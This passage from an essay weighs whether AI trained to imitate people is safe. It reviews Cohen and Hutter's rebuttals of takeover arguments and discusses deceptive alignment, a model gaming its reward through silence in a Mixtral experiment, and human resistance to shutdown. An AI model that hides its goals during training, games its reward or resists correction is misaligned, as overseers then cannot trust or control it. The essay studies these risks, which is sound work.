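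Log loss avoids this weakness because there is no judge to fool. The drawback is that it gives no absolute sign of poor performance, since we seldom know the entropy of the person's answers. (For a Sudoku with a single solution we do know it. The entropy is zero if the person never makes a mistake. For an essay we have no idea.)

Also, a source that is easy to imitate isn't necessarily easy to predict. Cao and Vempala's source, which picks two primes and writes their product first, is easy to imitate but probably hard to predict.

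Since the two methods fail in different ways, it makes sense to train with log loss and keep the judges for testing.

Some developers do train against judges. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes models that learn to pass for particular chatbot or Reddit users. In one example, the real user left a sharp comment, while two general-purpose models wrote long replies in the style of an assistant. The paper leaves open whether the trained models reason as people do. It also warns that a model nobody can tell from a specific person is ideal for impersonation and fraud. The safety argument doesn't cover this harm, because a judge who reads only a message asking Anna's bank to transfer money can't tell whether Anna sent it or an imitator committed a crime by sending it without her knowledge.

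### Cohen and Hutter's six rebuttals

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply the argument to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who expects a good imitator to cause extinction needs a very careful argument, and they rebut six arguments that it would.

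*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) argues that because people plan, a good imitator should learn to plan too, though probably not in exactly the human way. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, and the imitator might learn to plan without that limit. Such a planner could seek power as a means to its ends. Krueger was unsure how much this matters, and added that small errors in the imitation might be harmless.

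Cohen and Hutter reply that the training data would rule out the unlimited planner, because no person has ever behaved like one. Suppose, for example, that leaving out the limit makes the planner's program 10 bits shorter. A predictor that favours short programs then initially gives the unlimited planner 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times the weight of the limited one. Suppose also that whenever the two disagree, the unlimited planner gives the person's actual choice half the probability that the limited one does. Ten such choices cancel the initial advantage, and after 30 the odds against the unlimited planner are about a million to one.

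So the reply works very well if the data contain choices on which the two planners disagree. If the limit is ten years and the data consist of tasks that take an hour, the planners may never disagree, and then both match the person equally well. Neural networks also don't weigh hypotheses this neatly. A network might learn to plan in general before it learns the human restrictions, and be dangerous for part of its training.

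Christiano's argument, which he considers only possibly correct, is about predictors that give some weight to every explanation of their data. One explanation is that intelligent beings somewhere are broadcasting the data, and will later insert "mistakes" that serve their own interests when the predictor repeats them. Cohen and Hutter answer that these beings would have to choose which world to broadcast, so an explanation that draws the data from the same range of worlds without the beings is simpler. I find this plausible, but nobody can measure how long a program each explanation would need. A predictor with limited computing power also couldn't simulate a civilisation every time it had to predict a word, although it might find a way to reason about one with less computation.

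Two of the arguments are Yudkowsky's. The first, from 2008, is that a good predictor has to decide what to think about. The part that decides has the goal of accurate prediction, and could achieve it more surely by first taking control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter object that this part needs some model of what its choices do, and so far those choices have affected only the computation that leads to the next prediction. In the simplest model that fits this experience, its choices have no effect on the outside world, even if the predictor knows a great deal about that world. The objection seems right for a system trained on a fixed collection of texts. It would be less convincing if developers kept training the system on people's responses to its output, because its choices would then change its data.

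Yudkowsky's second argument, from 2023, is that an imitator that can simulate a person's planning must itself be able to plan, and might discover through planning that controlling people is useful. Cohen and Hutter point out that simulating a plan doesn't carry it out. If the imitator works out which emails a factory manager would send, the result is a list of emails in a computer's memory. The imitator also has to plan in the same limited, slightly lazy way as the manager, or it will predict the manager badly. If a developer connects the imitator to an email account, the emails can be sent, but the imitator's planning still has to match the manager's.

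The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a model that takes its own text to be the origin story of a superintelligence and continues the story until the superintelligence takes over. According to Cohen and Hutter, human authors can describe such a takeover but can't write instructions that would work, so a faithful imitator of those authors can't either. This argument doesn't cover crimes that human authors do know how to commit.

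### An imitator that waits

The sixth argument adapts the idea of *deceptive alignment*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. Suppose training produces a network with its own goal. If the network can predict that training will change it whenever it imitates badly, it may show every judge a perfect imitation during training and pursue its goal afterwards.

Cohen and Hutter first reply that nothing in imitation training requires the network to represent a world that continues after the current prediction. Deployed models often recognise tests, as the last section described, so trained networks can represent a good deal about their own situation. But those models have also had other kinds of training, so this doesn't show that imitation alone would have the same effect.

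Their second reply starts from the claim that a deceptive network must contain one part that computes what a person would do and another that decides whether to do the same. During training, the second part always approves. "A rock could do that," Cohen and Hutter write. They expect training to replace this part with something that always approves, and to put its weights to better use. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, partly because it depends on the network's design.

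I think this reply is weaker than the first. If the deciding part doesn't change the output on the training data, it doesn't change the loss, so training creates little pressure to keep or remove it. Similarly, the table for the hallway lamp survived because its failures after the tenth press hardly affected the average. Here the statistical match on the training data can be perfect, and safety depends entirely on the mechanism.

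### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An imitator without hidden goals may still fail in situations that its training data didn't cover, and log loss barely penalises some of these failures. Suppose a person never deletes a certain file, and the imitator deletes it with probability 0.001. The imitator's excess loss, which is the KL divergence from the person to the imitator, is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats. The KL divergence from the imitator to the person is infinite, because the person gives deletion zero probability. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) stress in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that training to imitate can be expected to make only the first number small. In a new situation, a careful imitator has to give some probability to actions the person would never take, because its training data isn't enough to rule them out.

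The imitator could instead let the person choose when it is unsure what they would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the person. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. When the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator lets the person choose with the remaining probability, θ.

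Let π(a) be the person's true probability of taking action a. If the true model is in the set, the imitator itself chooses a with probability at most π(a). The person, when asked, chooses it with probability π(a). The total is therefore at most

$$(1+\theta)\,\pi(a)$$

If the person would never take the action, it never happens. As the imitator learns, the models agree more and θ shrinks towards zero.

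In a small test, the imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. Four features of each restaurant mattered, such as whether it had vegetarian options, and there were 531,441 possible models of the human agent. Over 20 runs, the imitator averaged 487 requests for help per run, about 4% of its recommendations, and it never lost a client.

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a summary of this work for an online forum, presents it as a limit on what a hidden planner could do. A planner that had taken over one of the plausible models could make the imitator ask for help, but it couldn't make the imitator do anything the true model rules out.

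The guarantee holds only if the true model of the person is among the candidates. The researchers could list every candidate for restaurant preferences, but nobody can do that for a real person. According to the 2024 paper, how to approximate this kind of imitator with practical resources is still an open question.

Other arguments do not depend on modelling a person's mind. *When can a mimic surprise you?* argues that anyone who can forecast an imitator's training data can also forecast its behaviour, whether or not the imitator has goals. This argument requires only that the imitator match the data statistically, so it is most reassuring about prompts that resemble the data.

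*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a predictor that reports accurate probabilities about the world instead of imitating what people would say. The safety argument is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, so only a tiny fraction of the predictors with a given loss should be dangerous. Training is then unlikely to find a dangerous one unless something steers it there, and deceptive alignment is one proposed way that could happen.

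### Rewarding an imitator

When developers train an imitator further with rewards, they usually penalise it for departing too far from the original, so that it keeps behaving roughly like a person. Cohen and colleagues (2024) examine how well this works when the reward is imperfect and the actions that maximise it are harmful.

Suppose first that the developers limit the statistical distance between the new system and a perfect imitator. The paper proves that only reward-maximising actions become more likely. With a limit of 0.01, the system can put the full 1% of probability on the most harmful action available. It then uses all of the ε allowed by the inequality at the start of the section.

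Limiting the KL divergence from the new system to the imitator is safer, because doing something the imitator never does would make the divergence infinite. But real imitators give few actions a probability of zero. Always taking an action to which the imitator gives a probability of 0.001 adds only ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, to the divergence. If the action starts a simple pattern that the imitator then continues with high probability, the rest of the pattern adds almost nothing. For an idealised imitator, Cohen and colleagues prove that after any simple event that has never happened before, a system can switch to nearly reward-maximising behaviour while adding little to the total divergence, however well-behaved the people in the data were.

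They tested part of this on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict the next token. An agent built on it played a teacher, and its reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. Its divergence from the original model was limited to 20 nats per conversation. The agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program rated silence as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, since after a few empty replies the original model was also likely to produce more of them. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original model's teaching as better 89% of the time.

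If an imitator goes on to learn from rewards, we can no longer infer its behaviour from the people it first imitated. A program that learned Pac-Man from players who were kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind if it then trained for points. Cohen and Hutter therefore limit their conclusion to imitators. They consider long-term planning agents trained to be as competent as possible much more dangerous, and want regulators to treat the two differently. Adding rewards is still tempting, because people keep learning on the job for months and current imitators don't.

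### What people would do with more power

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named Matthew objected to the first premise of Cohen and Hutter's paper. He argued that no human has taken control of humanity because no human has been able to, so we have "zero data" on what people would do if they could. Another reader replied that most people lose interest in further wealth long before that point, and that hardly anyone would want to lose their family and friends. Matthew agreed that few people would choose extinction, but said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% would take ten trillion dollars without others' consent, given the chance. He expects imitators to be safe mainly because they won't be very powerful.

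A third commenter pointed out that some people, including some terrorists, do want mass death. The reply was that such people are unlikely to train the leading models. Still, an imitator of the whole population would reproduce its most dangerous members at their true frequency, and a developer may run the imitator billions of times.

Matthew's objection shows a limit of statistical matching. "People do not do X" is a claim about the human record, which a judge can compare with an imitator's behaviour. For an imitator with great power, the safety argument depends on the claim that people *would* not do X, and there are no human samples from that situation to compare. We could trust the imitator to act as a person would only if it had learned whatever in people governs how they use power, which is at least a partial mechanism match. Even then, it would be only as safe as a person with the same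 power.

Some people make a much more ambitious claim, that AI systems able to pass a strong enough Turing test would solve the problem of making AI do what we want. They imagine replacing everyone in the world with an imitator, one at a time, starting with presidents. If a replacement changed how the world turned out, we could use that change to tell which was the machine, so the imitator would have failed the test. If every imitator passed, the world would go on as it would have with people in charge.

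This is the hybrid argument from the first section, and the errors add up in the same way. After eight billion replacements, the chance of some outcome could differ by up to eight billion times ε. To keep the total below 0.01, ε has to be about one in a trillion, and that bound has to hold at each step when the judge is the entire rest of the world, observed for years.

Critics have a simpler objection: the test comes before the behavior that matters. A con artist can pass a bank's test for honest tellers and then empty the vault. Defenders answer that such an imitator never met the standard, since it didn't act like an honest person in every circumstance. That is true by definition, but it gives the bank no way to tell in advance who meets the standard.

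A system may be safe without resembling people. Image classifiers handle most new pictures well, even though they sometimes mistake a slightly altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus, which no person would do. A system's safety depends on whether its strange behaviour occurs in high-stakes situations and whether it takes a catastrophic form. Some differences from people would even be welcome. Most people would resist an attempt to shut them down or rewrite their values, but developers want AI systems that allow both. A judge could therefore tell such a system from a person by threatening to shut it down.
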